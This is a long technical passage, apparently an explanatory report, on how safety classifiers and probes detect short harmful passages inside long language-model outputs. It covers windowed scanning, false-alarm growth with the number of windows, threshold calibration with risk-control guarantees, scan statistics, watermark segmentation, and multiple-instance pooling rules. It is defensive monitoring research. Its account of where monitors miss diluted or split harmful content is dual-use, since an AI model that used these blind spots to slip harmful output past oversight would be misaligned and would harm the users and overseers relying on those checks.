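Lowering the whole-text threshold could also have recovered some of this recall. This is hard to rule out on the main benchmark because Chen and colleagues compare the methods at different false-alarm rates. Their tests on padded responses are better evidence for windows. They added Wikipedia text to responses from two other safety test sets, bringing them to between about 1,000 and 16,000 words. On one set, windows raised average F1 from 51.8% to 78.5%, but false alarms also rose, from 26.3% to 31.5%. On the other, F1 rose from 53.6% to 76.0% and false alarms fell from 24.9% to 23.7%.

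The fall in false alarms is surprising because the procedure keeps every "unsafe" verdict from the first pass. Shorter inputs probably explain it by helping to prevent malformed output, which counts as a false alarm on harmless text. These two sets are also an easier case for windows. The original responses average about 700 and 800 words, so a response that is harmful throughout can fill several segments.

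### How false alarms grow with the number of windows

Suppose a classifier flags a harmless window with probability *a*, and its errors in different windows are independent. It leaves one window alone with probability 1 − *a* and all *m* windows alone with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*. The false-alarm rate per text under the OR rule is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^m

If each window has a 1% false alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text is 10% for 10 windows, 18% for the 20 checks in the NVIDIA example, and 63% for 100 windows. To keep the rate per text at 1% with 100 windows, a developer would need a rate per window of about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 windows.

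The smaller HaloGuard model has a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on short benchmark prompts. If each window independently had that rate, 57% of harmless 10,000-token inputs would trigger at least one false alarm across their 19 windows. The true figure could be well below that because many benchmark prompts are deliberately borderline and overlapping windows share half their text.

Correlation between windows can greatly change how many harmless texts are flagged. Suppose that 95% of harmless texts never set off the classifier, and that the other 5%, perhaps medical or legal texts, set it off in 20% of their windows. The average false alarm rate is then 1% per window. Over 100 windows, the system flags nearly all of that 5% and none of the rest, so the rate per text is 5%, compared with 63% if errors were independent. This is much better for most users but much worse for a nurse or a lawyer, because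 almost every long answer they receive sets off an alarm.

Chen and colleagues' measurements also depart from the simple formula. With 512-word segments, false alarms rose from 14.2% of texts with one segment to 22.2% with eight, 29.7% with 32 and 34.9% with 64. If each segment had independently had a 14.2% chance of a false alarm, the guards would have flagged practically every text with 64 segments. But the segments differed, since at most a few contained the passage from a safety benchmark and the rest contained filler that had already passed a panel of guards.

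A better model uses a false-alarm rate of 14.2% for the first segment and a small fixed rate for each further segment. A fixed rate of 0.44% matches the result for 64 segments, but the model then predicts 17% for eight segments and 25% for 32, both about five points too low. The measured rate rises faster at first and more slowly later, as expected if some guards or some texts are much more prone to false alarms than others.

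### Setting the threshold on whole texts

Since the correlation between windows is unknown, a developer can't calculate the false-alarm rate per text from the rate per window. Measuring the per-text rate directly is simpler. The developer collects harmless texts, scores every window in each and keeps only the highest score per text. These maxima already reflect any correlation between windows. With 1,000 texts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest maximum, so that ten texts set off an alarm.

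The harmless texts used to set the threshold need to match the length of the texts that the system will later check, because a text with more windows tends to have a higher maximum score. A threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of single-window texts could give them on 1% to 19% of texts with 19 windows. A threshold set on very long texts would be needlessly high for short ones and would miss harmful passages in them. A system that handles both could use a separate threshold for each range of lengths. If a guard scores several hazards separately, the calibration has to include all of them, since each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

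If a threshold gives ten alarms in 1,000 texts, the true rate may still differ from 1%, because another sample might have given a different threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called risk control to allow for this. Their monitor receives a safety score at each step of an output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They count at most one false alarm per output, however many steps it has.

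They offer two guarantees. One is conformal risk control, which bounds the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration samples. If the threshold flags *k* of *n* harmless calibration outputs, and the permitted rate is ε, it has to satisfy

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

For a 1% limit, a threshold set using 999 harmless outputs can raise at most nine alarms on them, and one set using 99 can raise none. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies. The other guarantee is stricter because it keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of possible calibration sets, such as 5%. It requires a more conservative threshold and usually more data.

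Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the minimum data needed for the stricter kind of guarantee. Suppose the threshold is the highest of the maximum scores from *m* independent harmless texts, counting all windows from one document as one text. The threshold is too low only if all *m* texts came from the lower-scoring part of the distribution. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, the probability of this is at most (1 − α)^*m*. To keep that probability at 5% or below, a developer needs 59 texts if α is 5%, 299 if it is 1% and about 6,000 if it is 0.05%.

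With so few texts, the threshold equals the highest score of any harmless text, and recall may be very low. In one of Gao's tests, a probe monitored an agent, and results were measured per case, with each case made up of ten attempts at the same task. The probe ranked attempts well, giving a random harmful attempt a higher score than a random harmless one 92% of the time. But at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per case, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt.

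In the same test, thresholds calibrated to give false alarms on at most 10% of cases gave them on 18.7% and 20.0% of cases in new data. Both guarantees assume that later texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. A new kind of task, user or document can break that assumption, as can a new version of the classifier. OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies based on its moderation model's scores after it upgrades the model.

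In the harmfulness tests of Schirmer and colleagues, calibrated thresholds kept false alarms within the chosen limit, but recall depended on the classifier, since calibration can't make a weak score more informative. Recall was close to 100% on single answers, scored by a small model trained to rate harmfulness token by token. It stayed below 80% on conversations of several turns, where Llama Guard read everything up to the current turn.

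The researchers compared the single threshold with a more complex method that learns a separate statistical model for each step. The threshold raised its correct alarms earlier and had competitive recall, but the complex method found more of the harmful conversations. The strictest false-alarm limit the researchers list is 5%, far above what a busy service could accept for blocking answers.

With one threshold for outputs of every length, the overall false-alarm rate can also stay within the guaranteed limit while the rate for long outputs exceeds it. Suppose half of all outputs are short, with false alarms on 0.2% of them, and half are long, with false alarms on 1.8%. The overall rate meets a 1% limit, but users who ask for long answers see nearly double that. Calibrating a separate threshold for each range of lengths applies the limit to each range, but each range then needs its own sample.

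A developer can also calibrate the threshold to limit misses and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on incorrect solutions to math problems. Misses stayed within the limit, but low limits produced many false alarms. Using this method for short harmful passages would require a calibration set of realistic long outputs that contain them, and such outputs are much harder to collect than harmless ones.

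### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless outputs vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is harmful and that the system has a recall of 90%. Among a million outputs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The number of false alarms depends on the rate per text:

| False-alarm rate per text | False alarms per million outputs | Harmful outputs caught | Precision |
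|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a reviewer would read about 111 harmless outputs for every harmful one, compared with between five and six at 0.05%. The lower rates are hard to achieve with windows, because a rate of 0.05% per text over 100 independent windows allows only one false alarm in 200,000 windows. The table also holds recall fixed, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would normally lower recall.

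The segmented guards in the Wikipedia test are far from these rates. With a 29.4% false-alarm rate and roughly 84% recall, they would raise about 3,500 false alarms in such traffic for every harmful output they caught. Their average precision was 80% on the benchmark, where most texts are harmful.

In a cascade, a 1% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for the first stage. Suppose the second classifier confirms 95% of the harmful outputs that reach it and clears 95% of the harmless ones. Together, the stages catch 85.5% of harmful outputs and raise about 500 false alarms per million outputs, for a precision of 15%. The second classifier examines only about 1% of the traffic. But its 95% clearance rate must hold for the harmless outputs that the first classifier flagged, which are likely to be the hardest to distinguish from harmful ones.

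## What does scan-statistic theory say about window width?

In a simple statistical model, a window works best when it is about as long as the harmful passage. A longer window mixes the passage with harmless text, and a shorter one contains only part of it. Shorter windows also need a higher threshold because a text contains more of them, so a single threshold does not suit every width. The model shows how much recall falls when the width is wrong.

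### Signal and noise in a window

Suppose a classifier scores each of the *n* tokens in a text separately. In harmless text, the scores are independent noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful text, *k* adjacent tokens at an unknown position score μ higher on average than the rest.

A window's raw score is the sum of its token scores. The noise in a sum of *w* independent scores has a standard deviation of √w, so dividing by √w puts windows of every width on the same scale. In harmless text, this standardised score again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal is the average amount the harmful passage adds to it.

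If the window is the whole text, the passage adds μk to the sum, and the signal is

μk/√n

If the window covers exactly the passage, the signal is

μk/√k = μ√k

A window that matches the harmful passage has a signal √(n/k) times that of a window covering the whole output, or 10 times when the passage makes up 1% of the output. A narrower window of length w inside the passage has a signal of μ√w, and a wider one containing the passage has a signal of μk/√w. A window half or twice as long as the passage therefore keeps 71% of the best possible signal.

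### A 100-token passage in a 10,000-token text

If a text of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens and μ is 0.6, a single harmful token is hard to recognise because its score rises by less than the ordinary variation between tokens. The signal is 0.6 × 100/√10,000 = 0.6 for the whole text and 0.6 × √100 = 6 for a window that matches the passage.

The detector divides the text into windows that do not overlap. We assume that the harmful passage exactly fills one or more windows or lies entirely inside one. If the detector is allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts and the *m* windows are independent, the false-alarm rate per window must be about 0.01/*m*.

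For windows of 100 tokens, *m* is 100 and the false-alarm rate per window is about 0.0001. The standardised score of a harmless window exceeds 3.72 at that rate, so the threshold is 3.72. The window containing the passage scores 6 on average, so the detector misses it only if noise lowers the score by more than 2.28. That happens about 1% of the time, so the detector finds the passage about 99% of the time.

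With windows of 10 tokens, there are 1,000 windows and the threshold rises to 4.26. The passage fills ten of them, each with a signal of 0.6 × √10 = 1.90. Each has a 0.9% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance that at least one does is 9%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Window width | Windows in the text | Threshold | Signal per affected window | Affected windows | Chance of finding the passage |
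|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10,000 | 4.75 | 0.60 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.26 | 1.90 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.72 | 6.00 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.09 | 1.90 | 1 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.60 | 1 | 4% |

The last column counts only alarms in windows that overlap the passage. Single-token windows do worst, even though those inside the passage contain no harmless filler, because they don't average away any noise and have the highest threshold.

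A smaller error in width lowers the detection rate much less. Windows of 50 tokens detect the passage 87% of the time and windows of 200 tokens 76% of the time, so an estimate of the passage length that is off by a factor of two is still useful.

The passage's position relative to the windows can matter more. If the passage straddles two 100-token windows equally, each contains 50 harmful tokens and has a signal of 3. Each window crosses the threshold 24% of the time, and the chance of finding the passage drops from 99% to 42%. With a stride of 50 tokens, another window covers this passage exactly. The threshold has to rise to about 3.89 because there are 199 windows, but the detector still finds the passage 98% of the time. In the worst position for these half-overlapping windows, two windows each contain 75 harmful tokens, and the chance of finding the passage is about 87%.

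Longer texts do little harm to a detector with the right window. In a text of a million tokens, the threshold for 100-token windows is 4.75, and the detector still finds the passage 89% of the time. The whole-text signal drops to 0.06, and the whole-text test finds the passage about 1.2% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm.

### The scan statistic and the limit of detection

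A developer seldom knows how long a harmful passage will be. One solution is to try every width and take the scan statistic, the largest standardised score over all windows examined. Joseph Naus and other statisticians developed a version with a fixed-width window, and an early use was to find time intervals with unusually many events. Walther (2021) recounts in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* that Martin Kulldorff and several others later pointed out that the width is usually unknown, so the search should cover widths as well as positions. Kulldorff's version looks for disease clusters on a map, adjusting for each area's population.

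Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, worked out how strong a signal must be for detection to be possible at all. For a passage that makes up a small part of a very long text, the limit on μ√k is close to

√(2 log(n/k))

where log is the natural logarithm. If the signal is reliably below this limit, no test can find every such passage noticeably more often than it raises false alarms. If the signal is somewhat above it, a suitable test finds the passage almost every time. Knowing *k* in advance does not lower the limit.

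The plain scan, which applies one threshold to all widths, needs a signal of about √(2 log n), however long the passage is. In the worked example, the limit is 3.03 and the plain scan needs 4.29. With μ still at 0.6, the shortest detectable passage is about 32 tokens at the limit and about 51 tokens for the plain scan.

The difference arises because the shortest windows determine the plain scan's threshold. Among *n* independent single-token scores, the highest is close to √(2 log n) when *n* is large. Among the *n*/*w* non-overlapping windows of width *w*, the highest is close to √(2 log(n/w)). Including overlapping windows changes this little, because they share most of their tokens. So in a harmless text, the highest score usually comes from a very short window. A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms from these windows is higher than necessary for long windows, and the detector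 misses long passages with weak signals.

These formulas are approximations for very long texts. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, simulated the plain scan on 10,000 scores and found a threshold of 4.71, compared with 4.29 from the formula. The detector would also catch a signal equal to the threshold only about half the time, so reliable detection requires a stronger signal.

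### Three corrections to the plain scan

The penalised scan lowers each window's score by roughly the maximum that noise alone would produce at that width. For a window of w tokens in a text of n tokens, this penalty is √(2 log(en/w)), where *e* is about 2.72. In a 10,000-token text, the penalty is 4.52 for a single token, 3.35 for a 100-token window and 2.57 for a 1,000-token window. The detector then compares the largest penalised score with one threshold. This penalty suits normally distributed noise, and other noise may require a different one.

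The blocked scan groups windows whose widths are within a factor of two of each other. It sets a separate threshold for each group by simulating harmless data instead of using a formula. The developer decides how much of the permitted false-alarm rate to allot to each group.

The third approach, the average likelihood ratio, combines the likelihood ratios of all windows instead of keeping only the best one. A window's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are if the window contains a signal than if it doesn't. In this model, the ratio for a window with standardised score *y* is exp(y²/2), with the signal strength chosen to fit the data. Averaging works well for long passages because they give many overlapping windows high ratios, but a short passage does this for far fewer windows. A window with a score of 6 has a ratio of about 66 million, but it adds only about 0.66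 to the average for a 10,000-token text, because the sum is divided by *n*², or 100 million. Chan and Walther therefore propose a condensed average over a much smaller set of windows, with coarser spacing for the longer ones. They could simulate its thresholds for a million scores in hours, and estimate that the full average would have taken hundreds of days.

Chan and Walther compared the methods on sequences of 10,000 scores with a fixed signal of 4 and false alarms on 5% of harmless sequences:

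| Length of the raised stretch | Plain scan | Penalised scan | Blocked scan | Average likelihood ratio | Condensed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scores | 38% | 37% | 41% | 28% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 72% | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 89% | 86% | 91% | 91% |

All three corrections helped greatly when the raised stretch made up at least a tenth of the sequence. When it made up only 1%, none was much better than the plain scan, and the uncondensed average was clearly worse. A developer mainly concerned with short harmful passages can reasonably use the plain maximum over widths.

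The penalised scan can be less sensitive than the plain scan at the shortest lengths. It is provably optimal for passages of every length, but only as *n* grows without limit. Walther and Perry show that such asymptotic results are too coarse to reveal differences that matter in practice, even for very long sequences. With 1,000 scores, for example, a single score has to reach 5.09 to raise an alarm in the penalised scan but only 4.14 in the plain one.

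Walther and Perry therefore measured the weakest signal that each method finds 80% of the time, with false alarms on 10% of harmless sequences. They report it relative to the theoretical limit. Converted back into standard units, their results for 10,000 scores are:

| Length of the raised stretch | Plain scan | Penalised scan | Adjusted penalty | Bonferroni scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 score | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
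| 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The plain scan needs nearly the same signal at every length, as the theory predicts. The adjusted penalty subtracts more from long windows than the original penalty does, which restores sensitivity to short ones. The blocked scan performs about as well when the shortest windows get the largest share of the false-alarm rate. The Bonferroni scan examines a sparse set of windows and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among them in advance, so it needs no simulation.

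In this table, the penalised scan has an advantage at length 100 that it lacked in Chan and Walther's simulation. The false-alarm rate may explain the difference, since Chan and Walther allowed 5% and also counted unusually low scores as alarms. A safety classifier would need a much lower rate than either simulation used.

Trying several widths lowers the detection rate only slightly, even with a cruder method. Suppose the detector in the worked example uses fourteen widths, about the number needed to go from one token to the whole text by doubling, and gives each an equal share of the 1% false-alarm rate. If one of the widths is 100, its threshold rises from 3.72 to 4.34. The detector still finds the passage 95% of the time, compared with 99% if the developer had known the right width.

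### Watermarks as a test on real text

Researchers can use watermarks to test these methods on real documents. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model adds to its output so that a detector with a secret key can recognise it. In one common design, the key and the preceding token or tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the language model favours green tokens. About half of the tokens in unmarked text should be green. If each green token counts as +1 and each red token as −1, the scores in unmarked text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the statistical model. A passage with 75% green tokens has a μ of 0.5.

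Watermarked passages are hard to detect in long documents in much the same way as harmful ones. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced WinMax, a scan that tries every window width. In *WaterSeeker*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) then measured how much the width matters. They inserted one watermarked segment of 100 to 400 tokens into each of 300 Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens, and kept 300 texts without a watermark. A detection counted only if the flagged region overlapped the real segment.

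Tests of the whole text missed at least 98% of the marked documents. They also raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold would probably have found some of them. Windows did much better. These are the results for the red-green watermark in text from Llama-2-7B:

| Windows examined | Marked segments found | False alarms per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 62% | 0.3% | 1.8 s |
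| 200 tokens | 70% | 0.3% | 1.8 s |
| 300 tokens | 66% | 0.7% | 1.8 s |
| 400 tokens | 59% | 0.3% | 1.8 s |
| Every width | 81% | 1.7% | 1,632 s |
| Every fiftieth width | 78% | 1.7% | 34 s |
| WaterSeeker | 79% | 1.7% | 1.8 s |

The best fixed width was near the middle of the range of segment lengths. Trying every width found 11 percentage points more of the segments. This comparison slightly favours the full search, because it raised five false alarms on the 300 unmarked texts, while the fixed widths raised one or two. WaterSeeker, the method of Pan and colleagues, gets nearly the same result as the full search. It averages the scores in 50-token windows to find suspicious regions, then tries many start and end points only near the edges of those regions.

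The fixed windows erred in the directions the model predicts. Windows of 300 and 400 tokens found none of the strongly marked segments under 150 tokens, while WaterSeeker found 67%. Among weakly marked segments over 350 tokens, 100-token windows found 38%, 200-token windows 63% and WaterSeeker 81%. Each of these groups probably contains fewer than twenty documents, so the exact percentages mean little.

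### Dyadic windows

A scan can cover many widths with less computation by using only powers of two. In *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide a text into adjacent windows of 32 tokens, then again into windows of 64, 128 and so on. A 10,000-token text has about 620 of these dyadic windows, compared with 50 million possible windows of all widths and positions.

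Any passage long enough to contain a dyadic window contains one at least a quarter of its length. A passage of 2*w* − 1 tokens contains a complete window of width *w* wherever it starts. Let *w* be the largest power of two for which the passage has at least 2*w* − 1 tokens. The passage then has fewer than 4*w* − 1 tokens, since otherwise the next power of two would also qualify, so *w* is more than a quarter of the passage's length. For example, a 100-token passage always contains a complete 32-token window, and it contains a complete 64-token window for a little over half of its possible starting points.

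Because the signal grows with the square root of the width, a quarter of the length preserves half of the signal. That can still be too little, as in the worked example, where the guaranteed 32-token window has a signal of 3.4, below the threshold of about 4.2 for 620 windows. Larger windows often help, but the passage can fall where windows of every width split it. If token 8,192 is in the middle of the passage, the best windows are two of 64 tokens, each with 50 harmful tokens. Together they find the passage only 57% of the time. The sparse sets of windows that Walther describes avoid this problem by letting windows of similar width overlap, and the number of windows still grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

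In tests on real text, dyadic windows worked much better than this worst case. Zhao and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked text so that 10% of each document carried a watermark, and compared dyadic windows with a whole-text test at the same false-alarm rate per document. That makes the comparison fairer than the one in WaterSeeker. On news articles with passages from LLaMA-7B, they found:

| Watermark | False alarms per text, both tests | Found by whole-text test | Found by dyadic windows |
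|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the preceding tokens | 3.4% | 60.2% | 91.2% |
| One fixed green list | 3.0% | 5.8% | 95.8% |
| Gumbel, which uses random numbers instead of lists | 2.6% | 65.0% | 100% |

The whole-text test did especially badly with the fixed list. A likely reason is that common words are then always green or always red, so the share of green tokens in unmarked text depends on the document's vocabulary.

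Zhao and colleagues also kept the marked passage at 300 tokens while lengthening the text from 3,000 to 18,000. With the fixed green list and passages from another model, Mistral-7B, dyadic windows at the middle of three thresholds found at least 97% of the passages at every text length. The whole-text test found 1.2% in the shortest texts and none in the longer ones. Because the thresholds per window stayed the same, longer texts had more chances of a false alarm. Based on the statistical model, raising the thresholds to compensate would probably reduce recall, but by far less than testing the whole text does.

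Knowing the distribution did not make the false alarms predictable. In the first row of the table, Zhao and colleagues set a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per window. A 3,000-token text has about 180 dyadic windows, so the rate per text should be at most 0.2%, whatever the correlation between windows. The measured rate was 3.4%, so the rate per window must have been much higher than intended. Repetition is a probable cause. When a phrase recurs, the same preceding tokens produce the same green list, so the phrase gets the same scores each time and the scores are no longer independent.

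### Where safety scores depart from the model

Unlike watermark detection, safety classification doesn't even start with a known score distribution. A safety classifier learns to score text from examples, and it can give very different scores to harmless texts on different subjects.

Independence between neighbouring tokens is also unlikely. A probe's scores for two adjacent tokens depend on nearly the same context, so if one is too high, the other probably is as well. Averaging then removes less noise. Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019), in *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, calculated the effect when each value has a correlation of ρ with the one before it and the correlation fades steadily with distance. The smallest detectable rise grows by a factor of

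√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.7, this is 2.38. In the worked example, it would reduce the chance of finding the passage with a matching window from 99% to about 12%, even after the developer corrected the threshold. If the developer kept the old threshold, the detector would raise a false alarm on more than 99% of harmless texts. Enikeeva and colleagues also assume that the detector knows the correlations and the length of the raised stretch, so a real system could do worse.

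It matters less whether the score rises by the same amount throughout the passage. Walther and Perry point out that their results for varying signals depend only on the average rise, since a window's score is a sum. Watermarks are an example of an uneven signal. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) assumes only that watermarked tokens score higher on average by some minimum amount. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) gives more weight to less predictable tokens, because a token that the model was almost certain to choose carries little evidence of a watermark.

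An uneven signal changes which width is best. Suppose a 100-token harmful passage still adds 60 to the sum of scores, but ten scattered tokens add 6 each and the other 90 add nothing. A 100-token window still detects the passage 99% of the time. Single-token windows, which detected the evenly spread signal 0.2% of the time, now detect it almost every time. The window should therefore match the stretch over which the scores rise, which may be much shorter than the passage a human would mark as harmful. The harm in an address may lie in four words, while a set of instructions may look harmful only when the scores of many sentences are added up.

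When a classifier reads the whole prefix, its scores may stay high after the harmful passage ends, as they did after the address in the profile of Mara Voss. A test for a lasting change suits such scores, and the length of the harmful passage is little help in choosing the window width.

The model also treats a window's score as the sum of separate token scores. That fits a probe with a moving average, but a guard model processes all the words in a window together and can weight a few of them most heavily. In Chen and colleagues' Wikipedia test, lengthening the text 128-fold would reduce the signal about 11-fold if guards behaved like a whole-text average. The guards' average recall and false-alarm rates imply a reduction of roughly fourfold. Guards therefore seem to lose less from dilution than the model predicts, though figures averaged over thirteen guards can only suggest this.

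One way to handle unknown noise is to subtract the text's own average score before scanning. This helps when all of a text's scores are somewhat high, perhaps because it is about medicine. Walther and Perry find that this works about as well as knowing the true baseline, except for the longest windows. The danger for a safety classifier is that a response that is harmful throughout would also raise its own baseline and might then look normal.

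Another option is to compare a text with shuffled versions of itself. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues, 2015) studies a scan that sets its threshold by shuffling the observed values, and another that replaces the values with their ranks. The rank version is less sensitive to extreme scores and needs only one calibration for each text length. But shuffling single tokens destroys the correlation between neighbours, so the threshold would be too low for most safety scores. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses overlapping windows, which also produce correlated values, so it resamples whole blocks of neighbouring values instead. Even with block resampling, a harmless paragraph about poisons in a cookery article could stand out as much as a harmful one.

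The blocked scan is easier to adapt because the developer can set its thresholds using real harmless texts instead of simulated noise. Calibration works as it does for a single window width, except that the developer records each text's highest score at every width and sets the thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate per text within the limit. Recall can't be calculated from the theory, so the developer has to measure it on long texts with realistic harmful passages.

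## How can a classifier learn which passage is harmful from whole-text labels?

Most safety datasets label only whole responses, but developers can still use them to train a classifier that scores individual tokens or sentences. The classifier scores each part of a response, a pooling rule combines the scores, and training adjusts the classifier until the combined scores match the labels. The trained classifier may give its highest scores to the harmful passages, or to something else that harmful responses tend to share.

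Researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced it with the example of a locksmith who must work out what shape of key opens an office supply room. Each staff member hands over a key chain that includes a working key, but doesn't say which key it is. The paper's real application was drug design, where a test shows whether a molecule binds to its target but not which of the molecule's many possible shapes did the binding.

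In current terminology, the key chain is a bag and each key is an instance. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative otherwise. For a safety classifier, the bag is a response, the instances are its tokens or sentences, and positive means harmful.

Labeling a whole response harmless gives much more information about its sentences than labeling it harmful. If a forty-sentence response is harmless, so is each of its sentences, which gives the classifier forty correctly labeled examples. If the response is harmful, the label shows only that at least one sentence is harmful.

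### Five pooling rules and their gradients

Let *y*ᵢ be the score of sentence *i*, between 0 and 1, in a response of *n* sentences. These rules turn the sentence scores into one score *y*:

- Mean: y = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ
- Maximum: y = max yᵢ
- Noisy-OR: y = 1 − Π (1 − yᵢ)
- Linear softmax: y = Σ yᵢ² / Σ yᵢ
- Attention: y = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Noisy-OR treats the scores as independent probabilities and calculates the chance that at least one sentence is harmful. Linear softmax is a weighted average in which each score is its own weight, so high scores count for more. In attention pooling, a separate part of the network learns the weights *w*ᵢ.

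The usual training loss is −log *y* for a harmful response and −log(1 − *y*) for a harmless one. Each training step moves a sentence's score in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the pooled score *y* changes with that sentence's score *yᵢ*. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives the gradients for all of these rules except noisy-OR, whose gradient is (1 − *y*)/(1 − *yᵢ*).

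Suppose the third of five sentences is harmful and scores 0.8. The fourth is harmless but looks suspicious, and scores 0.4. The other three score 0.1 each. Suppose the learned attention weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score | Gradient, harmful sentence | Gradient, suspicious sentence | Gradient, each other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
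| Maximum | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Linear softmax | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

When the label is "harmful", training raises every score with a positive gradient and lowers every score with a negative one. When the label is "harmless", it does the opposite.

Mean pooling raises the scores of all five sentences equally, including the four harmless ones. It also penalises a perfect classifier. If the harmful sentence scored 1 and the others 0, the pooled score would be 0.2 and the loss 1.6. With one harmful sentence in 500, the pooled score would be 0.002 and the loss 6.2. The classifier could reduce that loss only by giving harmless sentences higher scores.

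Taking the maximum sentence score matches the definition of a positive bag exactly, but only the highest-scoring sentence in each response receives a gradient. If a response has two harmful sentences, the one with the lower score does not contribute to training. If a harmless sentence scores highest early in training, the classifier learns from that one instead.

Noisy-OR also fits the definition, but many small scores add up to a large one. Forty harmless sentences that each score 0.05 give a pooled score of 0.87. For a harmless 1,000-token response to have a pooled score of 0.01, the average token would have to score about 0.00001.

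Linear softmax is the only rule in the table that can lower some scores in a harmful response. It raises scores above half the pooled score, here 0.28, and lowers the rest. This pushes the scores of the three ordinary sentences towards 0 and the score of the harmful one towards 1, but it also raises the score of the suspicious sentence. Correcting that mistake requires harmless responses that contain similar sentences.

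### Right label, wrong passage

A classifier can label every response correctly and still score the wrong sentences as harmful. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives a simple example in which every bag (here, a response) contains one positive and one negative instance (here, a sentence). All the bags are positive, so no method can determine from the labels which kind of instance makes a bag positive.

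Safety data can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose every harmful response in a training set opens with "Sure, here is how", and no harmless response does. A classifier that flags only this opening would get every training label right but miss a harmful paragraph in the middle of an ordinary report. Adding harmless responses with the same opening would remove the shortcut, so the choice of harmless examples matters as much as the pooling rule.

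Attention pooling can produce wrong sentence scores even on harmless responses, because training can lower the pooled score by reducing a sentence's weight instead of its score. Suppose a harmless response has two sentences, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The pooled score is 0.14, so the response passes, but a system that used the sentence scores directly would wrongly flag the first sentence.

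Wang and colleagues observed this in audio, where a label may indicate that a recording contains a siren but not when it occurs. They trained a network on about 50,000 ten-second clips with whole-clip labels for 17 vehicle and warning sounds, and tested it on 488 clips with exact timings. Exponential softmax, their fifth rule, is an average weighted by exp(*y*ᵢ).

| Pooling rule | F1 for whole clips | Recall for one-second segments | Precision for segments | F1 for segments |
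|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3% | 27.7% | 49.0% | 35.4% |
| Mean | 50.0% | 48.5% | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5% | 42.0% | 45.6% | 43.7% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5% | 48.6% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Attention | 49.2% | 44.2% | 36.8% | 40.1% |

Except for max pooling, the pooling rules scored within 1.5 points of one another on whole clips, but their precision on segments differed by nearly ten points. Mean pooling labelled clips best but had the lowest precision on segments, as expected from its gradients. Max pooling missed the most segments.

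With two million training clips, linear softmax no longer had the highest F1 for segments (45.4%, against 46.8% for the mean), but it still had the lowest overall error rate. The mean may do better on these clips than it would on long responses, because a passing vehicle can fill much of a ten-second clip, while a harmful sentence may be one of five hundred in a response.

### How much can whole-text labels teach?

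*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that if the instances in a bag are independent draws from one distribution, learning from bags is no harder, up to a polynomial amount of extra work, than learning from single instances with one-sided label noise. Picking one sentence at random from each response and giving it the response's label produces this kind of noise, because a harmful sentence always gets the right label, while a harmless one gets the wrong label whenever another sentence in its response is harmful.

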